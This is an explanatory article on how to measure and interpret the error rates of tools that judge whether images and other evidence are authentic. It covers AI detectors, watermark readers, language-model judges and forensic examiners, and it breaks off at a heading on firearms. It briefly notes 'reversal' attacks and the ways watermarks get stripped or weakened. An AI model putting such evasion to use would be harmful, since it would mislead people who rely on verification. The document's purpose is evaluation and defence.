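# Validating the Error Rates of AI Systems That Judge Whether Evidence Is Authentic

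## What an authenticity verdict is and how its errors are counted

An authenticity verdict is a judgement on whether a photograph, video, recording, document or other record is what the person offering it claims it to be. Courts have long relied on human experts for such verdicts, for example on disputed signatures. Newsrooms, online platforms and ordinary users now also get them from software, much of it built on AI, because AI tools can produce convincing pictures and voices in seconds. A verifier is any system or person that gives such a verdict. Validating a verifier means measuring, before anyone relies on it, how often it accepts inauthentic records, how often it rejects authentic ones, and on what kinds of material it makes these errors.

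In a typical case from November 2026, a picture spread online that seemed to show heavy damage to the PIF tower in Riyadh after a Houthi attack. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact, in *AI picture of Saudi tower attack circulates online* (2026), reported that OpenAI's detector had flagged the picture as made with OpenAI's own tools. The fact-checkers also found that it did not match photographs that the Saudi authorities had released, and they rated the claim false.

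In that case, the detector's flag agreed with a second piece of evidence that did not come from a machine. An editor who had only the flag would have needed to know what it meant and how often the detector raises it wrongly. Both depend on the kind of verifier.

### Four kinds of verifier

A trained classifier is a program that has learned the statistical differences between genuine items and fakes from large sets of labelled examples. Given a new item, it outputs a score, say from 0 to 100. A verdict of "fake" means that the item resembles the fakes in the training material more than the genuine items. A score of 97 can be read as a 97% chance that the item is fake only if someone has checked the scores against items with known answers, and even then the chance depends on how common fakes are among the items being judged. A low score is weak evidence that an item is genuine if the item came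 from a generator whose output was not in the training material. Vendors differ in how much they disclose about accuracy. When NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, looked at image detectors in May 2026, the firm AI or Not advertised "98.9% AI Detection Accuracy" on a public academic data set, while ZeroGPT gave no accuracy figure for its image detector.

A watermark reader, such as OpenAI's detector, looks for a signal that the maker of an AI tool planted on purpose. OpenAI's developer guide, *Content provenance*, describes two signals. One is SynthID, a watermark from Google DeepMind that sits in the image or sound itself. The other is a Content Credential, a signed record of a file's origin and editing history that travels with the file under an open industry standard, C2PA. According to *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026),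 a watermark encoder makes slight changes to the content that people hardly notice, and a decoder later recovers them. A digital signature protects the attached record and becomes invalid if anyone tampers with the record.

"Detected" from such a reader is strong evidence, but only that this signal is in this file. "Not detected" is much weaker evidence. OpenAI lists the ordinary reasons for a missing signal: someone stripped the metadata, compression or cropping weakened the watermark, the picture came from an older model, or another company's model made it. For Content Credentials, OpenAI's tool returns "detected" only if a valid credential names OpenAI as its issuer and records an act of AI generation, so a picture with a valid credential from a rival's image generator returns "not detected". The tool also reports its two signals separately and gives no overall answer, so an image may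 have one signal without the other.

A missing watermark does not show that an item is genuine. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* tells users that if the check finds no SynthID watermark, Google's AI did not create or edit the image. This is too strong, because the watermark may escape detection after many alterations, as the same page later acknowledges. Coverage also varies between Google's tools. The Gemini chatbot recognises only content from Google's own AI, whereas the public SynthID Detector also covers partners such as OpenAI and NVIDIA, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, so the two could give different answers about the same OpenAI image. The fact-checking site Lead Stories (2026) calls the presence of a watermark "a very strong indicator", but says its absence can simply mean that someone used a different tool.

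Even a correct detection may answer a different question from the one the user has in mind. Kohli (2026), in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, announced Google's public detector on 7 October. Two weeks later, Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's SynthID detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Google updated the detector after the investigation. Whether or not those labels were correct, "made" and "edited" are separate claims. If a press officer uses an AI tool to tidy the background of a real photograph, "edited with AI" is true and "fake" is, for most purposes, false. Evaluators can't mark the verdict right or wrong until they settle which question it was supposed to answer. Young and colleagues also describe "reversal" attacks, which make genuine content look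 synthetic or synthetic content look genuine. They note that a valid record of origin does not prove the content true, since its worth depends on how far one trusts the signer.

A language-model judge is a general-purpose AI model that a user asks for an opinion. It may point to odd shadows, cite a news report or give no checkable reason, and "fake" means only that the model produced that answer. In a trial by Full Fact, most of the models wrongly said that an AI-generated picture of a cabin window on a Ryanair flight was real. A model's answer may also draw on a watermark reader. Google says that Gemini, when asked about a video, scans for the SynthID watermark and also uses "its own reasoning" to compose the reply. One reply can therefore combine a watermark decoder's reading with a model's guess, and these have quite different error rates.

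Human examiners in forensic laboratories mostly judge whether two things came from the same source. A fingerprint examiner compares a smudged print from a crime scene with a suspect's finger, and a document examiner compares a disputed signature with undisputed ones. *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies* (Khan and Carriquiry, 2023) describes the conclusions examiners can reach. American firearms examiners choose between identification (same source), exclusion (different sources) and inconclusive. Document examiners may have up to nine grades of conclusion.

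### The two errors and the threshold between them

Counting errors requires ground truth, the correct answer for each item, which the testers know and the verifier does not. Researchers can get it by making the fakes and taking the genuine photographs themselves. It is rarely available in casework. For the politicians' five pictures, outsiders had only the detector's label and the word of the people who posted them.

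With ground truth in hand, two errors are possible. A false alarm is a genuine item that the verifier calls fake. A miss is a fake that it calls genuine. A classifier commits more of one or the other depending on its threshold, the score above which it calls an item fake. Take an invented classifier and 1,000 items, half of them genuine and half fake:

| Threshold | False alarms (of 500 genuine items) | Misses (of 500 fakes) | Correct verdicts (of 1,000) |
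|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 150 (30%) | 10 (2%) | 840 |
| 50 | 25 (5%) | 50 (10%) | 925 |
| 80 | 5 (1%) | 150 (30%) | 845 |

Every row uses the same classifier and the same items. Raising the threshold from 20 to 80 cuts false alarms from 150 to 5 but raises misses from 10 to 150. Reducing both at once requires a better classifier or easier material. The right-hand column shows that accuracy is about 84% at both thresholds, even though the classifier wrongly flags 30 times as many genuine photographs at 20 as at 80, so a single accuracy figure gives a user little information. Which setting is better depends on the harm each kind of error does and on the base rate, the share of fakes among the items.

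A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this trade-off for every possible threshold. The vertical axis shows the share of fakes that the classifier catches, and the horizontal axis shows the share of genuine items that it wrongly flags. The table gives three points on the curve: 98% of fakes caught with 30% of genuine items wrongly flagged, 90% with 5%, and 70% with 1%. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes the curve as one number, the chance that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine item. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Joining the points in the table with straight lines gives an AUC of about 0.96.

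An AUC of 0.96 is excellent as a measure of ranking, but it averages over all thresholds, including many that no newsroom would tolerate, and a newsroom uses a classifier at only one. Two classifiers can have the same AUC while one catches 70% of fakes at a 1% false-alarm rate and the other catches far fewer at that rate. If a study reports only the AUC, readers can't work out how many genuine items the tool would wrongly flag as fake in use.

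Many verifiers may also answer "inconclusive". Suppose the invented classifier calls items fake above 80, genuine below 20, and inconclusive in between. It now makes only 15 errors (5 false alarms and 10 misses), but it answers "inconclusive" on 285 of the 1,000 items. Its error rate is 1.5% if the denominator includes those items and 2.1% if it doesn't. The difference is modest here, but in real tests of examiners the treatment of inconclusives can change the result enormously, and forensic scientists disagree about how to score them.

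Human examiners also have thresholds, though these can't be read directly. Albright, Baltimore and colleagues (2023), in *Science, evidence, law, and justice*, give the example of a fingerprint examiner who sees photographs of mutilated murder victims and, without noticing, begins to accept weaker similarities as a match. They also summarise a modelling study by Bill Thompson, which showed that small shifts in the threshold can have a large effect on accuracy. Examiners who know they are being tested may use a different threshold than they do in casework, so their error rate on the test may not apply to casework.

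The term "false positive" can be confusing because it means different things in AI detection and forensic comparison. In papers on AI detectors, a "positive" is a verdict of fake, so a "false positive" is a false alarm. The chief executive of AI or Not used the term this way when he told NewsGuard that low image quality can sometimes contribute to false positives. In forensic comparison, a "positive" is a match, so Khan and Carriquiry define the false positive rate as the proportion of times examiners wrongly conclude that two samples came from the same source.

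The two usages can give the same error opposite names. Suppose an examiner compares a forged signature on a will with signatures that the dead woman certainly wrote, and wrongly concludes that she wrote this one too. A forensic study would count a false positive, but a detector study would count a false negative because a forgery passed as genuine. It is clearer to call errors in authenticity verdicts false alarms and misses, and errors in comparisons false identifications (wrongly "same source") and false exclusions (wrongly "different sources").

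### The precedent in forensic science

Forensic science went through this argument first. For much of the twentieth century, examiners cited their experience as proof of their accuracy. Albright and colleagues reproduce a courtroom exchange in which a witness said his error rate was zero because "in every case I've testified, the guy's been convicted". DNA analysis later provided an independent check and exposed wrongful convictions that had rested partly on faulty forensic testimony. Congress ordered a review, which a National Research Council committee published in 2009. According to the National Academies' *'Badly Fragmented' Forensic Science System Needs Overhaul* (2009), the committee found that no method except nuclear DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to link evidence to a specific person or source consistently and with a high degree of certainty. The committee considered claims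 of zero error in fingerprint work implausible. It called for studies of how often examiners make mistakes and why, information that courts had lacked while admitting some of these methods for decades.

Seven years later, President Obama's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists and engineers, reviewed the main comparison methods in *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016). PCAST accepted fingerprint analysis, largely because of research the FBI had led after 2009, but reported that its false-identification rate could be as high as 1 in 306 by one study and 1 in 18 by another. It found only one well-designed study of firearms analysis and wanted more than one. It found no appropriate studies of matching a shoeprint to a particular shoe by its marks of wear. The bitemark studies, none of them properly designed, typically showed false-identification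 rates above 10%. The council also held that experience, certification and professional consensus cannot replace measured error rates.

PCAST distinguished two kinds of validity that also matter for AI verifiers. Foundational validity means that a method can work in principle, as shown by tests in which several groups measured its accuracy and consistency under conditions like those of its intended use. Validity as applied means that the examiner used the method properly in a particular case. Showing this requires evidence of the examiner's own accuracy, a record of the work that others can review, and testimony that claims no more than the studies support. The expert should also show that the samples in those studies resemble the sample in dispute, because an error rate measured on clear fingerprints, for example, cannot be assumed to hold for a faint smear.

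The same gap exists when a newsroom uploads a screenshot of a video that has passed through three messaging apps. Even an excellent record on original files would not cover the detector's verdict on that screenshot. OpenAI advises users to check the original file where possible, because screenshots, cropping and format conversion can erase or weaken its signals.

PCAST also distinguished objective methods, whose steps are defined so exactly that a machine or a person using little judgement can carry them out, from subjective ones, which depend on an examiner's judgement. Researchers can check each step of an objective method, but a subjective method needs a black-box study, in which many examiners judge items with known answers and researchers score only the conclusions. A trained classifier is automatic, like an objective method, but a reviewer cannot check its internal steps one by one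 against a written standard, so in practice it needs black-box testing too.

The FBI (2016) rejected much of this. It argued that PCAST had invented its own criteria without showing that scientists in general accepted them, and it objected in particular to the claim that proficiency testing, which periodically tests examiners on known items, is "the only way" to establish validity as applied. The objection about general acceptance concerns PCAST's authority to set the standard and does not provide another estimate of how often examiners err, which a court or an editor still needs.

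Limited access can hinder the testing of software, which should otherwise be easier to test than people because it does not tire. Google says the Gemini app allows each user about ten image checks in any 24 hours. At that rate, an outsider with one account would need about 100 days to test 1,000 images.

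## What base rates, costs and sample sizes imply

Users can work out some of what they need to know about a verifier by arithmetic, before anyone runs a test. Suppose a verifier catches 95% of fakes and raises a false alarm on 5% of genuine items. Both rates describe how it treats items whose status the testers already know. An editor looking at a "fake" verdict instead needs to know how likely the item is to be fake, given that verdict. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, stresses that these are different probabilities. They are connected by Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability given new evidence.

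### From error rates to the chance that a verdict is right

The theorem is easiest to use with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. A 1% chance is odds of 1 to 99. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

odds of a fake after the verdict = odds of a fake before the verdict × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the verdict is if the item is fake than if it is genuine. For the example verifier, it is 95% divided by 5%, or 19. If 1% of the items are fake, the verdict raises the odds that an item is fake from 1:99 to 19:99, a probability of 19/118, or about 16%. If half the items are fake, the verdict raises the odds from 1:1 to 19:1, a probability of 95%.

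Counting gives the same answer. Schnell uses these error rates for an imaginary detector of AI-written essays. Among 10,000 essays, 100 of them written by AI, it flags 95 of the 100 and also 495 of the 9,900 that people wrote. Only 95 of its 590 flags are right. That share is the positive predictive value, and it varies greatly with the base rate although the verifier stays the same:

| Base rate of fakes | "Fake" verdicts that are right | "Genuine" verdicts that are wrong |
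|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.005% |
| 1% | 16% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 68% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 95% | 5% |
| 90% | 99% | 32% |

A "genuine" verdict has a likelihood ratio of 5% to 95%, or 1/19, so it divides the odds that an item is fake by 19. The error rates at the top of the right-hand column are tiny largely because fakes are scarce. At a 1% base rate, someone who called every item genuine without looking would be wrong only 1% of the time. At a 90% base rate, nearly a third of "genuine" verdicts are wrong. The column's figures also depend on the fakes resembling those in the test. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) cautions that an item with a negative result may still come from a generator new to the detector.

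When fakes are rare, the false alarm rate matters far more than the share of fakes caught. If the example verifier caught every fake, its likelihood ratio would rise only from 19 to 20. Cutting its false alarms from 5% to 0.5% would raise the ratio to 190, and at a 1% base rate about 66% of its "fake" verdicts would then be right. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which concerns tools for predicting rare violence, gives the general bound. At a 1% base rate, a flag is right at least half the time only if the likelihood ratio is at least 99, whether the flag comes from software or a person.

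Two verifiers with the same accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how often their flags are right. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (Singh, Verma and colleagues, 2026) compared an ensemble, which combines the scores of several image detectors, with its best member. On 1,000 real and 1,000 AI-generated faces, both gave the right verdict 94.7% of the time, but the single detector wrongly flagged 7 real faces and the ensemble 66. If 1% of faces were AI-generated, 56.5% of the single detector's flags would be right, against 12.8% of the ensemble's. The real and generated files had different compression histories, which may have made the task easier, so neither percentage can be assumed to hold for other images.

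The mix of items in a test can also make a verifier look better than it is. In *VendorBench-100* (2026), a test of deepfake image detectors, 79% of the images are fake, so a program that calls everything fake scores 79% accuracy. But its likelihood ratio is 1, so its verdict doesn't change the odds that an image is fake.

Some real verifiers are not much better than that. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for AI tools that check the references in scientific papers, estimates that if 2% of references are false, only 4.0% of the flags from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 would be right. This implies a likelihood ratio of about 2, meaning that a flag roughly doubles the small chance that a reference is false. The 2% is a guess. One count found false references in 53 of 4,841 papers (1.1%) at a large AI conference, but each paper has many references, so the share of references that are false must be lower than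 1.1%.

Base rates are rarely known precisely, and they depend on how items reach the verifier. A platform that scans every upload may have a base rate near the top of the table, while a fact-checker who examines only pictures that already look doubtful may have one near the middle. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) recommends reporting predictive value over a plausible range of base rates.

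Better engineering can raise a likelihood ratio only so far. Schnell sets out a standard result for detecting AI-written text. If a text could have come from either a person or an AI, no detector can tell from the words alone which one produced it. With equal numbers of human and AI texts, the lowest possible average error is half the overlap between their probability distributions. The example verifier errs on 5% of each kind, so it could exist only where the overlap is 10% or less. A watermark can lower the minimum error because it gives the verifier something else to observe.

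### What each mistake costs

Knowing that an item has a 16% chance of being fake does not settle what to do about it. That depends on the harm from each kind of mistake. Let p be the chance that the item is fake, with the verdict taken into account, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Calling the item fake then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(false alarm), because the call is wrong only if the item is genuine. Calling it genuine has an expected cost of p × C(miss). The first is smaller when

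p > C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(miss)]

Charles Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) sets the decision threshold, the probability of fakery needed for a "fake" verdict, by comparing the harm of each kind of error. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss, as it might be where a "fake" verdict amounts to an accusation, the threshold is 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. With a 1% base rate, or odds of 1 to 99, reaching that threshold takes a likelihood ratio of 9 × 99 = 891. The example verifier's ratio is 19. To reach 891 while still catching 95% of fakes, it would need a false alarm rate of about 0.1%.

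Suppose a finance clerk receives a video call in which the chief executive asks for an urgent transfer. A false alarm may require only a phone call to the executive's known number, while a miss could cost the whole sum. If a miss is nine times as costly as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 10% and the necessary likelihood ratio to 11. The example verifier's flag is then enough reason to delay the payment, even though five out of six flagged callers will be genuine.

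A more realistic cost ratio might be 1,000 to 1, which puts the threshold for ringing back at about 0.1%. A 1% base rate already exceeds that, so the clerk should ring back by default. Only a "genuine" verdict, which lowers the chance of a fake to about 0.05%, would justify skipping the call. This again assumes that the 5% miss rate holds for the fakes this fraudster can make.

Ho and colleagues give a similar example for a whole organisation, in which 100 of 100,000 interactions are attacks. A defence that stops 90% of attacks and lets 99% of legitimate interactions through would stop 90 attacks and interrupt 999 legitimate interactions. They argue that an organisation may reasonably accept more false alarms if each one leads only to a callback before a large payment than if it blocks an ordinary call. They also suggest checking only at high-value decisions, where attacks are likely to be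 more common, so that a larger share of the interruptions would stop attacks.

The harm from a wrong verdict depends on the action that follows it, and one flag can lead to several different actions. A 16% chance that a photo is fake is ample reason to ask the photographer for the original file, but it is far too low to justify publishing an accusation that the photographer lied.

### Screening 10,000 employees for ten spies

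The same arithmetic applied when the US Department of Energy used the polygraph, or lie detector, to screen staff at its nuclear weapons laboratories. The polygraph records bodily responses such as heart rate while a person answers questions. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) considers a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 that includes ten spies. It assumes an AUC of 0.90, which is better than the research gave reason to expect.

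| Threshold | Spies who fail the test | Loyal employees who fail | Share of failures who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 of 10 | 1,598 of 9,990 | 0.5% |
| Set to limit false alarms | 2 of 10 | 39 of 9,990 | 5% |

At the second threshold, the test classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly but passes eight of the ten spies. A test that passed everyone would be more accurate, at 99.9%.

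The same test looks fairly good in a criminal investigation where half the suspects are guilty. Of 10,000 suspects, 4,800 would fail at the first threshold, and 4,000 of those would be guilty. The likelihood ratio is about 5 in both settings. The National Research Council calculated how many innocent people a test flags for each guilty one, and found that the base rate affects this number far more than the test's accuracy or threshold does. The number is about 1,000 times higher when one person in 1,000 is guilty than when one in two is.

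The council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for agencies to rely on in screening employees. If they used it at all, a failed test should lead only to a detailed investigation, not to action against the employee. Doctors sometimes screen with imperfect tests, but they can usually follow a positive result with a more accurate test. The polygraph had no such follow-up. A newsroom often does, because it can look for the original file or for other pictures of the same scene, as Full Fact did with the tower in Riyadh.

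It was also unclear what the test was meant to detect. Officials told the council that they were looking for serious security breaches. Yet 85 of the first 2,000 employees screened showed a significant response and then won clearance after admitting minor infractions, and the examiners seemed to count these cases as successes. If the target is espionage, those 85 are false alarms, unless some were hiding something worse. If the target is any infraction, they are correct detections, but many of the employees who passed were probably misses, because the council heard repeatedly that almost everyone with a clearance had committed some minor infraction. The labels "made with AI" and "edited with AI" raise the same difficulty.

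### When two verifiers agree

A natural response to a weak flag is to run a second verifier. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first and the two are independent, meaning that a false alarm from one on a genuine item makes a false alarm from the other no more likely, and a catch by one on a fake makes a catch by the other no more likely. The likelihood ratios then multiply. If both flag an item as fake, the combined ratio is 19 × 19 = 361, and at a 1% base rate the chance that the item is fake rises from 16% with one flag to about 78% with two. In a batch of 10,000 items, both verifiers would flag about 90 of the 100 fakes and about 25 of the 9,900 genuine items. If one verifier classifies an item as fake and the other as genuine, the ratios cancel and the chance returns to 1%.

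This improvement depends largely on the two verifiers making errors independently. If the second verifier were a copy of the first, its agreement would add no information, and the share of correct flags would stay at 16%. For an intermediate case, suppose the second verifier repeats 30% of the first one's false alarms instead of 5%. Both would then wrongly flag 1.5% of genuine items, the combined ratio would be about 60, and only about 38% of the double flags would be correct.

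Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, tested combinations of three freely available detectors on 2,000 AI-generated images and 2,000 photographs. When a flag from any one detector was enough, the system caught 95.7% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 20.7% of the photographs. When at least two had to agree, it caught 69.5% and wrongly flagged 1.7%. That is a large gain, but smaller than it would have been if the detectors' errors were independent. Given their separate false alarm rates, at least two independent detectors would have agreed wrongly on about 19 photographs, but these did so on 33. The likelihood ratio for agreement was therefore about 42 instead of about 74.

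Ali also notes that a stricter threshold on a single detector likewise produces fewer false alarms but fewer correct detections, and leaves the comparison to later work. So the experiment does not establish that agreement between detectors works better than one well-adjusted detector.

Detectors that share components can make the same errors. Three of the five scores in Singh and colleagues' ensemble came from versions of one detector that prepared images in the same way. When the researchers tested a one-pixel image, the system failed to produce those three scores and a fourth. The remaining score indicated that the image was almost certainly real, but the ensemble, which had not been trained to handle missing scores, returned a 99.85% probability that AI had made it. Requiring scores from at least two detectors of different design would have prevented that verdict.

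Language models also make many of the same mistakes, even when different companies build them. Guneet Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The study used a formula from survey statistics to convert the correlation between the models' errors into a number of independent votes:

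effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1) × average correlation]

The nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, adding judges could not raise this above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99%.

Part of this clustering may arise because some items are hard enough that otherwise unrelated judges fail on them together. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) reports that all 32 judges were wrong on 38 items in one set, when independence would predict far fewer than one, but notes that differences in difficulty could also produce this pattern. Kohli measured difficulty by how much human annotators disagreed about each item and found that it explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall. Whatever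 the cause, a unanimous verdict is weaker evidence than it looks.

Verifiers of different types can still make correlated errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found such errors even between language models and a different type of AI judge. Users cannot always spot shared errors by looking for contradictions among the answers, because models that share a consistent mistake do not contradict one another (*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, 2026). Measuring how often two verifiers are wrong together requires many items with known answers.

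### How many items a test needs

Suppose a verifier examines n genuine items and raises no false alarms. Its true false alarm rate could still be above zero. If the rate is r, the chance of a clean run is (1 − r) multiplied by itself n times. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for r gives approximately

r = 3/n

If a system judges n genuine items without a false alarm, the 95% upper bound on its false alarm rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were any higher, a run with no errors would happen less than 5% of the time. The bound is about 3% after 100 items and about 1% after 300. Showing that the rate is below 0.1%, roughly what the nine-to-one cost example required, takes about 3,000 genuine items without an error. One error raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the testers would then need about 4,700 items.

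A small test with no false alarms can easily mislead. One of Ali's detectors raised no false alarms on a subset of 200 photographs but raised one on the full set of 2,000. Hive's commercial detector also raised none on the 200, and Ali puts the upper bound on its false alarm rate at 1.83%. The rule above gives 1.5%, but Ali used a stricter two-sided interval. At a 1% base rate and a 1.83% false alarm rate, more than half of Hive's flags would be wrong, even though it caught 84% of the fakes. Hive allowed only 100 queries a day, so a test on 3,000 genuine photographs would have taken a month.

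A good verifier can also fail a test of the minimum size. If its actual false alarm rate is 0.05%, half the permitted level, it has only about a 22% chance of judging 3,000 items without a false alarm. Testers who want a fair chance of confirming such a rate need a larger sample and should decide in advance how many false alarms to tolerate.

The rule requires independent trials, but files are often not independent. Suppose the 3,000 genuine items are 30 frames from each of 100 videos. If the lighting in one video causes a false flag, the verifier may flag all 30 frames. The formula for effective votes also applies here. With a correlation of 0.5 between frames from the same video, the 3,000 frames carry as much information as about 194 independent items, and the upper bound after a test with no false flags is about 1.5% instead of 0.1%. The items must also resemble those the verifier will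 judge in use.

### Thresholds that shift with the rest of the case

A test measures a verifier at one threshold. Software keeps its threshold until somebody changes it, but a human examiner's threshold may move from case to case. Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, calculated how such shifts would affect fingerprint evidence, using a statistical model fitted to the results of a large test of examiners on pairs of prints with known answers. In the model, pairs from the same finger usually look more alike than pairs from different fingers, but the two ranges overlap, and an examiner reports an identification when the similarity passes a threshold.

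At the threshold that fitted the test results, an identification had a likelihood ratio of about 500. Thompson measured the threshold in standard deviations above the average similarity of prints from different fingers. Lowering it from 2.97 to 2.75 cut the ratio to about 250, and lowering it to 2.0 cut the ratio to 38.7. The ratio falls because false identifications, which are very rare at first, multiply quickly as the threshold drops, while correct identifications are already common and become only somewhat more frequent.

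An examiner might lower the threshold after hearing that the suspect has confessed. Thompson calls such information task-irrelevant, because a confession does not change how similar two prints would look if they came from the same finger or different ones. Information that the print came from a curved surface is task-relevant, because the curve affects how the print should look.

Thompson quotes forensic researchers who have argued for using the confession. Under the cost rule, an examiner who already has good reason to think the suspect guilty should need less from the fingerprint, and may then give the right answer more often. But the jury decides the case, and it hears about both the confession and the identification and will probably treat them as separate pieces of evidence. If the confession lowered the examiner's threshold from 2.97 to 2.0, jurors who give the identification its usual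 weight overrate it about thirteenfold. The examiner may have become more accurate while making the court less accurate, which Thompson and others call the "criminalist's paradox".

Thompson then built a simple model of a court that relies on an eyewitness and a fingerprint examiner. A guilty suspect was 87 times as likely to be convicted as an innocent one when the examiner used the highest threshold, and 9 times as likely when the examiner used the lowest. Thompson counted a false conviction as ten times as bad as a false acquittal. By that measure, the highest threshold gave the best overall results when 10% of suspects were guilty, and the lowest did when 90% were. An examiner who could tell strong cases from weak ones might therefore improve outcomes by adjusting the threshold. Thompson doubts that examiners can do this, since what they know of a case comes mainly from the police and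 prosecutors, and adds that doing so would put innocent suspects at greater risk.

The court is deliberately artificial, and Thompson acknowledges that little is known about how examiners set thresholds in real casework. The fall in the likelihood ratio is more secure, because in any model of this kind with two overlapping bell curves, a lower threshold makes an identification weaker evidence.

The same double counting can happen with a language-model judge. If an editor uploads a picture with its caption and the name of the account that posted it, the model may call the picture fake partly because the account looks unreliable. If the editor then combines the model's verdict with the account's poor reputation, the editor has counted the reputation twice. Giving the model only the picture avoids this, but the model then cannot answer some questions, such as whether a photograph shows the event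 its caption describes.

### Reporting the strength of the evidence

A verifier can avoid the threshold problem by reporting a likelihood ratio and leaving the verdict to someone else. Examiners in parts of Europe already do this. A fingerprint examiner may report, for example, that the observed similarity is 1,000 times more probable if the prints share a source than if they don't. The court combines that figure with the other evidence and decides how much certainty it needs. The examiner doesn't need to know the base rate or weigh the harm of a wrongful conviction against that of a wrongful acquittal.

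For software there is a further advantage, because a bare verdict throws information away. The invented classifier from the previous section catches 90% of fakes at a threshold of 50 and wrongly flags 5% of genuine items, so its "fake" verdict has a likelihood ratio of 18. Splitting its scores into bands shows how much that average conceals:

| Score | Share of fakes | Share of genuine items | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a fake at a 1% base rate |
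|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 80 | 70% | 1% | 70 | 41% |
| 50 to 80 | 20% | 4% | 5 | 5% |
| 20 to 50 | 8% | 25% | 0.32 | 0.3% |
| Below 20 | 2% | 70% | 0.03 | 0.03% |

A user who sees only "fake" cannot tell a 41% chance from a 5% chance.

The percentage a detector displays does not by itself give the chance that a text is AI-written. Schnell notes that "98% AI-generated" might be the proportion of sentences that resemble AI writing rather than a probability. If it is a probability, and correct for a collection that is half AI-written, it corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 49. In a class where 1% of essays are AI-written, the same result means a chance of about 33% that the essay is AI-written.

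Critics of likelihood ratios object that examiners have too little data to put numbers on their impressions, and that nobody has adequately validated the numbers they give. Thompson accepts this but replies that a plain "identification" rests on the same unvalidated judgement and hides the uncertainty. It is harder to answer the concerns that lawyers and jurors may find a likelihood ratio more difficult to understand than a plain conclusion, and that an examiner who has heard about a confession might report a higher ratio. Thompson therefore advises laboratories to keep such information from examiners whichever way they report.

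Developers can calculate the ratios by testing their software on labelled items. But a ratio of 70 measured on original files may not hold for screenshots, even if the user chooses the base rate carefully.

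## Open tests of forensic examiners with known answers

Likelihood ratios have to come from tests on items with known answers. For human examiners, these tests are usually black-box studies. In the design Khan and Carriquiry describe, researchers pair a sample of unknown origin with one or more samples of known origin, some from the same source and some not. In the better studies, the unknown sample may match none of the known ones, so examiners can't find the answer by elimination.

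These studies measure accuracy, which is how often conclusions match ground truth, counted separately for same-source and different-source pairs. They also measure repeatability, which is how often one examiner reaches the same conclusion on seeing an item again, and reproducibility, which is how often different examiners agree about an item. Consistent conclusions can still be wrong, because an examiner can repeat the same mistake.

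### Fingerprints

Most later work followed the model of a test that the FBI ran with the research organisation Noblis. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of fingerprints each, from a pool of 744 pairs. The first print in each pair was like those found at crime scenes, and the second came from a known finger. For pairs from different fingers, the researchers chose lookalikes that came up in searches of an FBI database covering 58 million people. The software showed examiners the second print only if they judged the first good enough to use. They then chose identification, exclusion or inconclusive.

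In 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers, examiners made six false identifications, or 0.1%. They made false exclusions in 7.5% of comparisons of prints from the same finger. Only five examiners made a false identification, but 85% made at least one false exclusion, although 65% had said they knew of no false exclusions in their own work since training. Ulery and colleagues note that examiners work in a culture that treats a false identification as the worse error, which would favour a high threshold for declaring a match.

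The 0.1% applies only to prints that the examiner thought usable. In 23% of all decisions, the examiner judged the crime-scene print to be of no value and made no comparison. Examiners also differed greatly in how often they reached a definite conclusion. On pairs from the same finger, one did so 15% of the time and another 64%. A high figure may reflect skill or a greater willingness to risk mistakes.

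No two examiners made the same false identification, so an independent second examiner would probably have caught all six. Examiners were more likely to make the same false exclusion. If false exclusions had been spread randomly across pairs, two examiners would both have wrongly excluded a matching pair about 0.3% of the time. The estimated rate was 0.85%, because some pairs misled many examiners. AI detectors that fail on the same images show the same pattern.

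Seven months later, the team retested 72 of the examiners on 25 pairs each without telling them they had seen the pairs before. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, found that examiners repeated 89.1% of their identifications and 90.1% of their exclusions. Most of the changed decisions became inconclusive. Examiners repeated 30% of their false exclusions and none of the four false identifications that the team retested, but four is too few to show that examiners never repeat such errors.

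A successor study tested whether a larger FBI database, which can supply closer lookalikes, had increased the risk of false identifications. Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, collected 14,224 responses from 156 examiners. On prints from different fingers, 0.2% of responses were false identifications, and the researchers saw no evidence of an increase. One participant made most of these errors. Without that person, the rate would have been about half as high or lower, so it depended heavily on who took part.

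### Firearms and the inconclusive answer

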